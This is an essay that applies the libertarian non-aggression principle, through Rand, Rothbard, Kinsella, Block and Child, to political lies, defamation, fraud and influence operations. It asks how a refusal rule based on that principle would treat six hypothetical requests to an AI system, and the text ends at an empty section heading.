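# Political lies and propaganda under the non-aggression principle, and whether an AI should help produce them

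## The non-aggression principle and the requests it has to judge

The non-aggression principle is the rule that no one may be the first to use or threaten force against another person's body or justly owned property. It allows force only in defence or redress. The principle belongs to libertarianism, a family of political views that puts individual liberty and private property first, and many libertarians treat it as the foundation of their politics. They have mostly used it to judge government actions such as taxes, conscription, drug laws and wars. It is less clear how the principle applies to speech, especially misleading political speech.

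The question has become practical because people now ask AI systems to write such words. Chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) can draft a speech, a news story or a thousand social-media posts in minutes. Someone has to decide which of these requests the system refuses, and a developer could base that decision on the non-aggression principle. How the system then handled a request for propaganda would depend on points that the principle's supporters dispute among themselves.

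### Force, or force and fraud

The two best-known statements of the principle come from American writers of the mid-twentieth century. Ayn Rand, a novelist who called her philosophy Objectivism, wrote in "The Objectivist Ethics" that "no man may initiate the use of physical force against others", and that men may use force only to retaliate against whoever started it. *The Place of the Non–Initiation of Force Principle in Ayn Rand's Philosophy* (Wright, 2022) treats the ban and the limited permission to retaliate as two halves of one principle. Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted to abolish the state, called his version the nonaggression axiom. In a chapter of *For a New Liberty* (1973) that the Mises Institute publishes as *Property and Exchange*, he wrote that no one, alone or in a group, "may aggress against the person or property of anyone else", and defined aggression as "the initiation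 of the use or threat of physical violence" against either. According to *No One Believes in the Non-Aggression "Principle"* (JudgeSabo, 2024), a hostile history by a pseudonymous critic, Rand had a version in print by 1946 and Rothbard by 1963.

Neither sentence mentions lying, but many libertarians include fraud in the rule. LPedia's *Non-Aggression Principle*, an entry in a wiki on the history of the US Libertarian Party, says people may make their own choices so long as these do not involve "the initiation of force or fraud against others". Fraud, roughly, means getting someone's goods by deceiving them. Libertarians disagree about what including it adds to the rule.

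For Rand, the ban on force already covered fraud. In her 1963 essay "The Nature of Government", which the Ayn Rand Institute reprints in *Individual Rights*, she held that only physical force can violate a person's rights and classed fraud as an indirect use of force. The swindler obtains goods "without their owner's consent, under false pretenses or false promises", and so has no more right to them than a thief. The legal theorist Stephan Kinsella, writing for Mises Wire, reaches much the same conclusion by calling fraud a type of theft.

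The layout of the Libertarian Party's principles, by contrast, makes fraud a separate prohibition from force, with its own basis. The party's founding statement says that people may live as they choose if they do not "forcibly interfere with the equal right of others" (Libertarian Party, 1972). That clause names only force, and fraud appears later, in a list of individual rights. In the national platform's version of that list, republished by the Libertarian Party of Nebraska, the ban on initiating physical force falls under the right to life, while fraud falls under the right to property, along with robbery, trespass and "misrepresentation".

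The Atlas Society's *Understanding Force and Fraud* (2010), an essay that starts from Rand's theory, lists four possible positions on fraud. Rand's was that fraud is indirect force and violates rights. The others are that it is neither force nor a violation of rights, that it is force but violates no right, and that it violates rights without being force. The last is closest to the party's layout. The essay also distinguishes fraud from malicious deceit that obtains nothing, such as giving a motorist false directions.

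How much lying the principle forbids depends on which of these positions one accepts. If fraud counts only as a way of taking things, a lie that takes nothing falls outside the principle, however much damage it does. If fraud is a violation in its own right, it needs a clear limit, because a word as loose as "misrepresentation" could cover many campaign promises. The party probably does not intend that, since it lists misrepresentation among offences against property.

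### What people own

Rothbard used "aggression" and "invasion" as synonyms, and nobody can recognise an invasion without knowing who owns what, so the principle needs a theory of ownership. In his example, a man, X, seizes a watch from another man, Y. If Y had earlier stolen the watch from X, then X is only taking back his own property, even though it looks like theft.

Rothbard began with self-ownership, each person's right to control his or her own body free of coercion, and argued for it by elimination. If people do not own themselves, then either one class owns another or everyone owns an equal share of everyone else. He rejected class ownership because it denies human rights to people who are plainly human. He thought universal shared ownership was unworkable because nobody could act without everybody's prior approval. Since no one can keep watch on the whole population, a small group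 would end up supervising the rest, and one class would again own another. The argument assumes that a body must have an owner, which a critic can reject.

He then moved from owning bodies to owning things, arguing that a sculptor who turns clay into a statue owns the statue because he has, in John Locke's phrase, mixed his labour with the material. In his view, people come to own unowned resources by finding and transforming them, and they transfer ownership by voluntary exchange or gift. Rand instead based property on the right to life, arguing that someone with no right to the product of his effort has no means of sustaining his life.

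JudgeSabo dismisses the whole principle as either contradictory or "an uninteresting tautology". The watch example gives the charge of tautology some weight, because X can't tell whether he may take the watch if he knows only that he must not aggress. This is a limited problem for judging speech, provided that whoever applies the principle says openly what people own. But the dispute over political lies then becomes a dispute over whether people own their reputations (Rothbard thought not), their votes, or a mind that nobody has deceived.

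Rothbard did not object to influence as such. When critics complained that individualists imagine people living in a vacuum, he replied that individuals learn from one another all the time, and that each makes the final choice of which influences to adopt. Persuasion, unlike violence, leaves that choice to the listener. Lies are harder to classify, because the deceived listener still chooses, but from information that someone else has falsified. Rand's account has the same difficulty. She wrote that to violate a man's rights is to compel him to act against his own judgment or to take his values, and that physical force is basically the only way to do it. A voter who believes a forged story does act on his own judgment, but it is debatable whether that clears the forger of violating his rights. Writers also disagree about whether aggression includes indirect causes, as when one person's words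 lead another person to commit violence.

### Having a right and doing right

A libertarian can say that someone has a right to tell a political lie and still think the lie is wrong. In *Private Property and Collective Ownership*, the Jesuit philosopher James Sadowsky explains that saying a man has the right to do something means only that others would act immorally if they stopped him by physical force or the threat of it, not that he acts well. For example, he would not call it proper to sell addictive drugs to anyone who wants them, but he thought it wrong to use force against the seller. Objectors could still use any means short of force. He pointed to the Legion of Decency, which organised boycotts in the early 1930s of Hollywood films it disapproved of, and to "the old remedy of the raised eyebrow".

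Rothbard adopted the definition in *The Ethics of Liberty*, where he argued that political philosophy deals solely with the proper and improper use of violence, and that how a person exercises his rights is a question of personal ethics. He had already applied this distinction to speech in *For a New Liberty* (Mises Institute edition), where he called it immoral to level false charges against another person and added that the moral and the legal are "two very different categories".

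Under the non-aggression principle, calling an act "permitted" means only that nobody may answer it with force. A permitted act can still be shabby or cruel, and other people may denounce it, shun whoever did it and decline to take part.

### Propaganda, disinformation and influence operations

Propaganda is organised communication meant to influence political opinion by selecting facts, appealing to emotion or repeating a message. It doesn't have to contain falsehoods. A leaflet that lists every hospital a government closed, and none that it opened, can be accurate in every line and still badly mislead readers. Some propaganda is partisan but entirely true and not misleading.

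Political disinformation consists of statements about politics that the speaker knows to be false and spreads to mislead. A volunteer who passes on such a statement in good faith is therefore spreading a falsehood but not engaging in disinformation. This distinction is harder to apply when an AI system writes the statement, because the person who asks for it may know it is false while the system has no way to tell.

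An influence operation is a coordinated campaign to sway opinion that hides who is behind it, often through false accounts. Even if everything the accounts post about the world is correct, they mislead readers about who is speaking, how many people hold the opinion, and who paid to spread it.

### Lists and principles as refusal rules

A refusal rule is the standard an AI system uses to decide which requests to decline. The obvious way to write one is to list banned content, such as false voting dates, forged quotations and fake personas. A reviewer can check a draft against such a list quickly, and two reviewers will mostly agree. But the list doesn't cover content its drafters failed to foresee, and when two entries conflict, it gives no reason to prefer one.

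A rule drawn from a single principle replaces the list with a test, which in this case is whether the act would aggress against anyone. The test covers requests that nobody foresaw, but applying it requires facts that the requested text does not contain. The same sentence, "the polls open on Thursday", could be true, a mistake, a line in a novel, or an attempt to keep people from voting.

Since truth is not the test, a system following the principle might write a vicious falsehood that takes nothing from anyone. It might also have to hesitate over an accurate notice that helps a government call up conscripts, because Rothbard regarded conscription as slavery.

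Rand and Rothbard used the principle to decide when people may use force on one another. Deriving a rule for when an AI should refuse a request takes an extra premise, for instance that an AI should decline whatever counts as aggression and do everything else it is asked. Someone can accept the principle in full and still reject that premise.

### Six requests

Six requests to an AI system give the principle something definite to work on.

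1. A campaign worker wants a one-sided speech against a sitting mayor, in which every fact is true.
2. A user wants a news story reporting that a named candidate took bribes. The user has made the bribes up.
3. A fundraiser wants a letter that asks supporters for donations on the strength of a claim she knows to be false. The claim might concern what the money will pay for, or only what the other side has done.
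4. A user wants text messages that give one party's voters the wrong polling date, so that they miss the vote.
5. A user wants posts that urge a crowd to attack election workers.
6. A contractor wants a thousand invented citizens, each with a name and a life story, to praise a war online. A ministry is paying.

Falsehood and danger do not always coincide in these cases. The speech against the mayor contains no lie, and the posts about election workers may contain none either, since a call to attack is neither true nor false. Of the six, only the donation letter is meant to raise money from the people it deceives. The polling-date messages cause people to lose a vote, which they may or may not own. The thousand citizens might express only opinions that real supporters of the war hold.

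Two people who both profess the non-aggression principle could disagree about the ministry's request for reasons that have nothing to do with speech. Rothbard called taxation robbery and war mass murder, so for him both the money and the cause are suspect. He also described intellectuals who supply the state with excuses, which he said the libertarian sees as "fraudulent means of obtaining public support". Rand counted armed services among the proper functions of government, so she had no objection to a defence ministry as such.

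Each request raises three separate questions. One is whether the non-aggression principle permits it, which depends on whether the words invade anyone's property, whether they amount to fraud, and whether they make the speaker responsible for violence that other people commit.

Even when the non-aggression principle permits what a request asks for, it leaves open whether an AI should help, because declining to write something uses no force on anybody. Rand insisted that freedom of speech does not oblige others to provide "a lecture hall, a radio station or a printing press".

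The last question is whether the principle misses a real wrong. Rothbard imagined a society that believes redheads are agents of the Devil and executes the few it finds, to the great satisfaction of everyone else. He argued that someone who weighs benefits against harms might approve, because so many people are pleased and so few are killed. A defender of natural rights refuses to weigh them. That refusal protects the redheads, and it is the most attractive thing about the theory. But it may also mean that small losses to millions never add up to a wrong, unless at least one of the losers can show that someone invaded his person or property. A lie told to ten million voters could easily leave nobody able to show that.

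## Deciding whether a political lie invades anyone's property

Rothbard held that a lie doesn't invade even the property of the person it names. He argued this in a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* that Mises Daily reprints as *Knowledge, True and False*. In his example, Smith prints that Jones is a thief, knowing it is false. Rothbard concluded that the law may not stop Smith or make him pay.

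### Rothbard's argument about reputation

The argument starts from self-ownership, which for Rothbard covers a person's mind and the ideas in it, and lets him print whatever he likes with his own paper and press. If everyone owns his own mind, nobody owns anyone else's. Jones's reputation consists of what other people believe about him, and since those beliefs are in their minds, he doesn't own it. Only an invasion of person or property violates a right, so Smith's lie about Jones violates none of Jones's rights, and anyone who silences Smith by force becomes the aggressor.

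It doesn't matter that Smith knows the story is false. Rothbard wanted the law to judge an act by its objective nature and ignore the motive, which courts have trouble establishing anyway. On this view, disinformation has the same legal standing as an honest mistake.

Rothbard conceded "the gross immorality of spreading false libels about another person" but defended the legal right to spread them.

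He also argued that treating reputation as property would have absurd results. Suppose Brown is famous for his mousetraps until Robinson makes a better one. If Brown owned his reputation, Robinson would have damaged Brown's property merely by competing with him. A hostile book review would also be an invasion, as would a newsletter that warned investors off a company's shares.

These examples show that nobody can own a reputation the way he owns a watch. But they don't rule out a narrower right that would protect Jones only against damage from statements the speaker knows are false. Robinson told no lies and so wouldn't have violated it. To reject this narrower right, Rothbard also needs the premise that all rights are property rights, which a defender of libel law can deny. The economist Leland Yeager, whom Kinsella quotes in C4SIF's *Defamation as a Type of Intellectual Property* (2024),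 complained that Rothbard tried to squeeze every issue into his property framework. Yeager also found it odd that an Austrian economist would separate physical from verbal aggression so sharply, since the Austrian school stresses the subjective side of human affairs.

### From a named man to a policy

Rothbard did not apply the chapter to election lies, but its argument extends easily to them. Suppose a campaign knowingly makes the false claim that a new tax will close half the county's hospitals. The claim names nobody. If Jones has no case against Smith for lying about him, it is hard to see who has one against the campaign.

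The voters might have a complaint, since the campaign has misled them about something they need to understand. Rothbard's answer comes from his discussion of Watergate and the Pentagon Papers, two American scandals over government secrets. Many people appealed to the public's "right to know" to defend journalists who protected their sources. Rothbard replied that no person or group has a right to know anything, and that whoever has knowledge may share it or keep it to himself, even in court.

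That reply works better for silence than for lies. A lost motorist might have no right to a stranger's directions but still have a right not to be sent to the wrong town. To deny her the second right, Rothbard has to rely on the claim that the liar has not invaded anything she owns.

He came closest to the political case in *For a New Liberty* (Mises Institute edition), where he objected to laws against spreading rumours about a bank's insolvency. He considered these laws a special privilege for banks at the expense of free speech, and he made no exception for false rumours. A rumour that a bank is insolvent need not name any individual, and it could start a run that hurts thousands of depositors.

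The one-sided speech against the mayor is an easy case for this theory. Rothbard thought Smith had a perfect right to print true statements about Jones, even out of malice, and the right to keep silent lets the speaker leave out everything good about the mayor. The only complication is the source of the facts. Rothbard considered Green a thief if he revealed an invention that Brown had shown him on condition that he keep it secret. A speech based on documents from an aide who had promised confidentiality could raise the same problem, though an AI system could rarely tell from the request.

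The invented bribery story doesn't invade anyone's property either, even if the candidate loses the election because of it. He may respond in any way short of force. An AI system that refused only what counts as aggression would write both the bribery story and the hospital claim, unless one of them was fraud or made the writer responsible for violence.

Contracts can narrow this freedom. Rothbard said that a man who falsely shouts "fire" in a crowded theatre violates the contractual rights of the owner and the audience. Similarly, a website could require its writers to agree not to post invented news, and the person behind the bribery story would break that agreement by posting it there. The website's owner would then have a claim against that person, but the candidate still would not.

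### Who owns the listener's beliefs

Rothbard defeats Jones's claim by pointing out that the beliefs belong to other people. *Libel, Slander, and Reputation According to Rothbard's Theory of Libertarian Law* (Block and Pillard, 2020) explores whether those people can complain, and some strange implications of that question. Walter Block, an economist, is one of the best-known libertarian opponents of libel law. In the paper's running example, Chelsea persuades Brett that Amy, a cinema owner, is a crook.

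Block and Pillard argue that if Brett owns his thoughts, he can sell them. He might sell himself into slavery (Block considers such contracts valid, while Rothbard did not). Or he might sell Amy only the part of his mind that holds her reputation, as a condition of buying a cinema ticket. Amy would then own what Chelsea damaged, and could sue. If Brett had sold nothing, he could sue Chelsea himself for falsifying a belief he owned, whether the lie insulted Amy or flattered her.

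This would restrict speech far more than present libel law does, since every reader who believed a falsehood about someone could sue. A lie about a candidate that fooled ten million voters would let ten million people sue. Block and Pillard avoid this result by denying that anyone owns beliefs. In their view, property rights exist to settle conflicts over scarce things, and information is not scarce.

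They claim that a general lie, such as 2+2=5, would violate no property interest even if reputations were property, because it is too abstract. They never properly explain why Brett would own his opinion of Amy but not his opinion of arithmetic, or of a tax. Their final position doesn't need the distinction, though, because they acknowledge that if nobody can own a reputation, a lie about a person is no different from any other lie, and libertarian law permits both. Their argument about the bribery story therefore also applies to the hospital claim.

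Kinsella reaches the same conclusion by classing reputation rights with patents, copyrights and trademarks as intellectual property, all of which he rejects. In the C4SIF essay, he argues that owners have a right to the physical integrity of their things but not to their value, which depends on what other people think. Trademark and libel law both protect a good name by limiting what other people do with their own property. A trademark lets a firm stop a rival from putting a similar name on the rival's own goods, and libel law lets Jones restrict what Smith prints on Smith's own press.

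Kinsella's version avoids an inconsistency in Rothbard's chapter, which says that nobody can own the knowledge in someone else's head but also defends a form of copyright by contract. In Rothbard's example, Brown sells Green a mousetrap on condition that Green doesn't sell copies. Black, who has agreed to nothing, sees the trap and copies it. Rothbard held that Black violates Brown's property rights, because Black's title to the idea can be no greater than Green's. If Brown keeps a claim on an idea in Black's head, it is less clear why Jones can't have a claim on his neighbours' beliefs.

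### Libertarians who accept defamation law

Kinsella admits that few libertarians share his opposition to defamation law (the law of libel and slander). In *Block on Defamation* (Kinsella, 2025) he lists Rothbard, Block, himself and a few others as its main opponents, and he says that most Objectivists seem to favour reputation rights. The Objectivist philosopher David Kelley defended libel law in a 1986 debate with Nat Hentoff, a civil libertarian. Patrick Burke, another libertarian, supports defamation law because he thinks it is wrong to impose harm. Supporters and opponents of defamation law therefore give opposite answers about the bribery story.

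Jeff Deist, a critic of Rothbard's rule whom Kinsella takes seriously, argues that a false post calling a famous person a paedophile could reach hundreds of millions of people in a day and ruin him for life. Deist considers that worse than a punch on the nose in a bar, yet under Rothbard's rule only the punch gives the victim a legal claim. He would let common-law courts work out the answer case by case. Kinsella grants that lies may do far more damage than they used to, but replies that the test is aggression, not harm. A shopkeeper who takes a rival's customers harms the rival without violating his rights. Kinsella's reply is consistent, but it mostly restates the rule Deist questions.

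In a 2009 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan tried to reduce the defenders' position to absurdity. He wrote that the typical follower of Rand accepts defamation law and believes that artistic merit is objective, so that "*Atlas Shrugged* is a great book" is a literally true statement about Rand's novel. On those premises, a reviewer who calls it a bad book makes a false and damaging statement, and the law should punish him.

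Rand's followers can avoid this problem by limiting defamation to factual claims that a court can check. Block and Pillard draw a similar line while exploring how libel law would work. A newsletter's prediction that a company's shares will fall is an opinion, but a made-up report of an official investigation into the company is a false factual claim. The bribery story is clearly a false factual claim too.

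Caplan's other example, Singapore, is harder to answer. Western critics condemn its government for using defamation law to silence dissent, and Caplan asked what it does wrong if states may ban false, damaging statements. A defender of such bans can reply that Singapore abuses a sound law. But someone has to decide which accusations against politicians are false, and that person may owe his job to those politicians. Rothbard also thought that most damaging statements fall in a "fuzzy zone". For instance, whether it is true to call a man a liar depends on how many lies he must tell to count as one.

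Accepting defamation law would help the candidate in the bribery story but wouldn't address the hospital claim, which damages no one's reputation. Rothbard and his libertarian critics could easily agree about that lie.

Block himself has sued the *New York Times* for libel. He argued that the libertarian case against such suits protects only innocent people, and that the newspaper belongs to the ruling class. Kinsella rejects this as an endless slippery slope. He has a point, particularly about politics, where someone could place almost any party, ministry or large newspaper in the ruling class and so deny it the right to lie that other speakers would keep.

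### Whether legal lying would make people sceptical

Rothbard also made a practical case for legalizing libel. People now assume that an accusation is true because the victim would otherwise have sued. If everyone knew that false stories were legal, he predicted, readers would demand more proof and believe fewer of them. He thought the poor would gain most, since they can't afford to sue and have reason to fear suits from the rich. Block, writing on Econlib in 2023, expected accusations to come "so thick and fast" that they would lose much of their power, and AI systems could certainly produce them in that volume.

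The argument from rights doesn't depend on this prediction. According to Mises Wire's *Rothbard on Suits for Defamation*, libertarians would have to respect rights even if the consequences were bad. But the prediction matters to anyone who wants to know how much damage a permitted lie does.

The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel tested something close to it in *The Credibility Effect* (Arbel, 2022). He recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of the 186 who passed his attention checks. Half read that people in an imaginary state who made false accusations would probably be sued and pay heavy damages. The other half read that this was unlikely. Everyone then rated how likely four accusations were to be true, on a scale from 0 to 100.

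Ratings averaged about 10 points higher under the strict law. The gap was widest for a television report in which a businessman accused a contractor of paying a bribe. Its ratings averaged 66.1 under the strict law and 52.8 under the weak one. Arbel also asked how strongly people agreed that a woman accused in a blog post must be guilty if she didn't sue. Agreement averaged 52.6 under the strict law and 16.2 under the weak one, which is good evidence for Rothbard's point about victims who don't sue.

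The results support the direction of Rothbard's claim more than its size. Even under the weak law, a newspaper's unsupported charge of embezzlement received an average rating of 62.7, and the other three accusations averaged slightly above 50. Some participants chose 50 because they had no idea, so not every rating shows belief. The averages still fit poorly with Caplan's claim that most internet users ignore unsubstantiated accusations. When the law gave them no help, some participants asked for proof, but one rated the bribery charge at 70 because paying bribes is "just what contractors do".

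Arbel had told these participants what the law was, so he ran a second study in which 200 people in the United States and Britain rated how credible stories were before he mentioned the law. They then estimated the victim's chances of winning a lawsuit if the story was false. People who thought a lawsuit was more likely to succeed also tended to find the story more credible, with a modest correlation of 0.21. For the closest match to the bribery story, a news report that a local politician running for office had embezzled money, the correlation was only 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. This gives little reason to think that libel law affects how voters judge such stories. The Americans and the British also gave nearly identical estimates of the victim's chances, although such suits are harder to win in America, so repealing libel law might change beliefs very little until people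 noticed the repeal.

Where scepticism rises, it could also hurt true accusations. Arbel's participants didn't know which stories were true, and the weak law lowered their belief in all four. A reporter who had uncovered a real bribe would face the same doubt as someone who had made one up. *Free Speech and Cheap Talk* (Hemel and Porat, 2019) describes the reverse, a "warming effect" in which the threat of liability makes statements more credible. It adds that laws that favour plaintiffs more may worsen the harm to victims of defamation, which is partly Rothbard's point. But a theoretical model in *Regulating Speech with Bayesian Audiences* (Arbel and Mungan, 2019) does not support abolishing defamation law as the cure. In the model, strict laws make speech unreliable by deterring true criticism, and lax laws do so by failing to deter frivolous accusations.

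It is also unclear whether people need to be more sceptical. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by a wide margin, 1.12 standard deviations. They were also somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to increase belief in true news than to reduce belief in false news. However, the experiments asked people to judge accuracy, and people may be less careful when they scroll through a feed.

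Repealing defamation law would do even less to counter the hospital claim. The claim names nobody, so nobody can sue over it now. If people are more sceptical when lying is legal, they should already be sceptical of this claim.

Warnings about particular claims look more promising. *Fact checks work* (Reynolds, 2024) reports research in which they reduced belief in misinformation, and sharing of it, even among people who distrusted fact-checkers. General warnings about false news are riskier because they can also make readers doubt accurate reports. Legalising libel would work more like a general warning, because readers would know that any accusation might be false but would be no better at telling which ones were.

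## Checking whether the lie is fraud

Rothbard argues that lying should be legal because nobody owns the beliefs in other people's heads. But a donor does own the $20 in her bank account, and a lie that persuades her to hand it over may be fraud. Nearly all libertarians want to ban fraud, so they need a theory of fraud that covers this lie without covering every falsehood that sways a voter. Stephan Kinsella offers one under which nobody has a right to hear the truth.

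### Fraud as a kind of theft

Kinsella derives his account of fraud from a theory of contract. Lawyers usually treat a contract as a binding promise. Rothbard and another libertarian, Williamson Evers, treated it as a transfer of title, or ownership, from one person to another. *The Title-Transfer Theory of Contract* (Kinsella, 2024) defends a revised version. Kinsella argues that because an owner may keep other people away from his property, he may also let them use it or give it up to someone he chooses. He can attach conditions to the transfer, and if a condition isn't met, he still owns the property.

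In an example from Mises Wire's *The Problem with “Fraud”*, Karen pays Ethan $20 for a bucket of apples that he presents as fit to eat. She transfers the money on the condition that he isn't knowingly selling her rotten apples. Ethan knows the apples are rotten, so the condition fails and the $20 still belongs to Karen. Kinsella calls Ethan a thief because he is holding her money without her consent.

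Kinsella concludes that "merely lying is not a rights violation" and that fraud needs a victim whose property the liar took or used without genuine consent. If Kinsella put up a website claiming to have written *The Da Vinci Code*, he would be lying, and people might call him a fraud, but he would have defrauded nobody. He also doubts that a man commits fraud by claiming in a singles ad to look ten years younger than he is.

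Kinsella can condemn Ethan and still oppose libel law because Karen's complaint is about her money, not her beliefs. He also distinguishes fraud from failing to deliver. A debtor who turns out to be unable to repay has not misrepresented anything, so he has not stolen anything. By the same reasoning, a campaign that raises money for ten field offices and can afford only six has not defrauded its donors if it meant to open ten.

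### Three questions to ask of a request

The theory gives a test with three questions, and a lie is fraud only if the answer to all of them is yes.

1. Did anyone's property change hands, or did anyone use it?
2. Did the owner's consent depend on the false statement?
3. Did the speaker know that the statement was false?

An AI system gets the request before any property has changed hands, so it has to ask whether anyone would hand over property because they believed the text. If the user posted the invented bribery story for free, its readers would give up nothing. If the user sold it to a newspaper for $500 as genuine reporting, the newspaper would be a victim of fraud, but the candidate still would not.

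The question about consent can be read in two ways. Ferguson (2018), in *Can Libertarians Get Away with Fraud?*, imagines a seller who gets $1,000 for a car by lying about its condition. He calls the sale fraudulent because the buyer would not have agreed to the terms had she known the truth. Kinsella instead looks at the parties' words, custom and context to determine which conditions they attached to the transfer.

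The two readings usually agree, but they treat bluffing differently. Child points out in *Can Libertarianism Sustain a Fraud Standard?* (1994) that sellers almost always lie at first when a buyer asks for their lowest price. A buyer who knew the truth would have paid less, yet few people would call the lie fraud. Ferguson excludes it by limiting fraud to lies about the goods. Kinsella can exclude it because both sides expect bluffing, so neither makes the sale conditional on its absence. Kinsella's reading fits ordinary judgments better, but it is harder to apply because people leave most of their conditions unspoken.

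Kinsella's examples differ slightly on what the speaker has to know. In the Mises Wire essay, Karen's condition is that Ethan not *knowingly* cheat her. In the later chapter, one man trades bananas for apples on the condition that the apples are fresh. A seller who mistakenly believed his apples were fresh would still fail that condition, so he would have to return the bananas, but he would not be a thief. Similarly, a volunteer who raised money with a false story, believing it was true, might owe refunds without having committed fraud.

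### The donation letter

Suppose 10,000 supporters each send $20 in response to the fundraiser's letter, for a total of $200,000. The letter says the money will pay for buses to take elderly voters to the polls. The fundraiser knows it will instead pay off an old debt to a consultant.

Under Kinsella's theory, this is clearly fraud. He describes a loan that the borrower may spend only on remodelling a restaurant. If the borrower tries to buy lottery tickets with the money, ownership returns at once to the lender, and the purchase is theft. The donors also gave for a stated purpose. That purpose was false from the start, so the campaign never owned any of the $200,000, including the gifts of people who would have given without the lie.

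If a lie only counts as fraud when the donor would have refused had she known the truth, the sum is smaller. If 30% of the donors would have given nothing, the campaign holds $60,000 that belongs to 3,000 people. Another 1,000 might have given $10 instead of $20. They didn't agree to these terms either. Their claims add $20,000 if they can reclaim the whole gift, or $10,000 if they can reclaim only the excess.

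The fundraiser might instead tell the truth about the buses but make up a claim that the opponent took bribes. This case is harder because the fundraiser spends the money as promised. Kinsella notes that a title transfer can be unconditional, "as in the case of a gift". If these gifts were unconditional, no condition could fail, and the lie would not be fraud even though it raised money.

But Kinsella also treats good faith as a default condition of every contractual transfer, and he counts gifts as contractual transfers. When the parties have not addressed something, he thinks a court can ask what they would have agreed to if they had foreseen it. Few donors would have agreed to let the campaign keep their $20 if it had invented the bribes. The second letter is therefore fraud as well, though that is an inference from his general rule. Custom limits the rule. Donors expect fundraising letters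 to call every election the most important of their lives, so they can hardly claim they gave on the condition that it was true.

A letter can also mislead donors without containing a false sentence. It might correctly say that the campaign's advertisements cost $200,000 a week but omit that the campaign already has $2 million in the bank. Child distinguishes a weak fraud standard, which bans explicit lies about material facts, from a strong one that also bans false suggestions and deliberate omissions. He thinks libertarians certainly can't justify the strong standard, because a duty to volunteer facts is a claim on another person's services. Kinsella could more easily call the letter fraud, since he looks at what both sides understood, and donors might reasonably have understood that the campaign was short of money.

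These victims are much easier to find than the voters who believed the hospital claim, because the campaign's accounts list each donor's name and the amount given. Proving which 3,000 would have kept their money would be difficult, but Kinsella's reading doesn't require it.

### The wrong polling date

The text messages that give one party's voters the wrong polling date could do more damage than the donation letter, but they don't meet Kinsella's definition of fraud. The voters lose their votes, but the sender gets no property from them. He doesn't get the votes either, since nobody casts them. Even someone who thinks people own their votes would have to show that the sender took or used one, but he only got the owner to leave it unused. A voter might spend $3 on a bus to the polling station on the wrong day, but that money goes to the bus company, which did provide the ride. She is like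 the misdirected motorist in the Atlas Society's essay.

A libertarian who wants to condemn the messages could argue that they use the voters' phones. Kinsella says that a neighbour who comes to borrow a cup of sugar has implied permission to use the sidewalk and the door knocker. Someone who sends a text has similar permission to make a phone buzz, but perhaps not to deliver a lie. In that case, anyone who texts a fib to a friend is also trespassing. That comes close to a general ban on lying, which Kinsella rejects. The argument would work better for a voter who had signed up for messages on the express condition that they be accurate.

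The messages are therefore not fraud on this theory, although some legislatures have made sending such messages a crime. If a message also asked voters to pay $5 to confirm their registration, the sender would defraud them of the $5 but still not of the vote. Most people would consider the vote the more serious loss, which is a drawback of defining fraud by the transfer of property.

### Fake accounts on someone else's servers

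The contractor takes nothing from the people who read posts by his thousand invented citizens praising the war, but he does use the servers of the platform that hosts the accounts. Kinsella defines aggression as using someone's property without consent, and he thinks owners can change the usual permissions by saying so, for example with a no-trespassing sign. If the platform admits users on the condition that each account belongs to a real person, and the contractor lies about this a thousand times, he is using its servers without its consent, and the platform is the victim.

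This is an inference from Kinsella's theory, not an argument he makes. One line in the Mises Wire essay says that fraud requires an apparent transfer of title, which counts against the inference because a platform that admits a user keeps its title to the servers. But the essay repeatedly mentions using property as well as taking it. If "fraud" is the wrong word for what the contractor does, "trespass" would fit.

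Whether the contractor wrongs anyone doesn't depend on what the audience believes. He would wrong the platform even if all the posts were accurate and nobody read them, but he would wrong nobody by deceiving ten million people from his own website.

It matters whether the platform really imposes the condition. Kinsella thinks surprising terms buried in fine print never become part of an agreement, because the other side has not consented to them. A rule against fake people would surprise few users if the platform displayed it at sign-up. The rule would be weaker on a site where invented characters were common and the company had always tolerated them.

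A platform's owner might also consent to hosting the thousand fake citizens because he supports the war, because the ministry pays him, or because they make the site look busy. The contractor would then have permission to use the servers, and an AI system that refused only aggression would write the posts. But if the owner charged advertisers for reaching human readers and knowingly included the fake accounts in the count, he would be defrauding the advertisers. Ordinary readers would have a similar claim only if they had paid for membership on the condition that the other members were real.

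### Whether libertarians can ban fraud at all

The philosopher James Child argued that libertarians have no grounds for banning fraud. He reconstructs their theory from two basic rights, to oneself and to one's property. Force, threats of force and theft by stealth violate these rights. Because the theory holds that nobody owes anyone else aid, he adds a principle of self-responsibility, under which a competent adult who freely makes a bad bargain must accept the result.

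Child's test case is the nursery story in which Jack swaps his cow for three "magic" beans. Nobody forced or threatened Jack. Unlike a thief who hot-wires a car at night without the owner's knowledge, the men with the beans made Jack an offer, and he had every opportunity to doubt it. The theory assumes competent adults can judge how likely a claim is to be true. Jack failed to use that ability, so he has no right to get the cow back.

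By the same argument, the donors have no claim to their $20. They read the letter, could have questioned it, and paid. An AI system that followed Child's version of the principle would write either letter. Child thinks this result shows that supporters of free markets need a richer moral theory.

He also rejects Rand's argument that fraud is indirect force because the owner did not consent. If "consent" means informed consent, Rand assumes what she needs to prove. If it means only consent given without force, Jack did consent.

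Child adds that a ban on fraud would be hard to confine to the market. He asks how market lies differ morally from "bureaucratic, political, or social lying", which could hurt people more. He says a state that enforced truthfulness everywhere would be "a libertarian nightmare".

Kinsella replies to critics like Child in Mises Wire's *Fraud, Restitution, and Retaliation* that fraud is misrepresentation that undermines the consent a title transfer requires, and that they wrongly treat it as general dishonesty. On this view, Jack gave up the cow on the condition that the beans were magic. They weren't, so the cow is still his. His being gullible doesn't change that, just as a man who forgets to lock his door does not give his furniture to the burglar. By the same reasoning, a political lie is not fraud when the people it deceives hand nothing over.

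Child said in a footnote that his objections would also apply if the definition of a legitimate transfer included a ban on fraud. He took more seriously a related proposal, that buyers could demand a warranty that the seller's claims were true. He admitted that this "may be fatal" to his thesis if a libertarian state can enforce contracts, but he doubted that it can, because people might be just as responsible for spotting insincere promises as for spotting false information. This doubt is less of a problem for Kinsella, who does not think promises are enforceable.

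Kinsella's reply is strong for the letter about the buses, which states its purpose, but weaker for the letter about the invented bribes, where the condition is unspoken. If a court adds a condition of good faith because nobody would knowingly agree to be lied to, it comes close to enforcing the duty of truthfulness that Child says libertarians cannot derive.

### Borrowing a moral theory from outside

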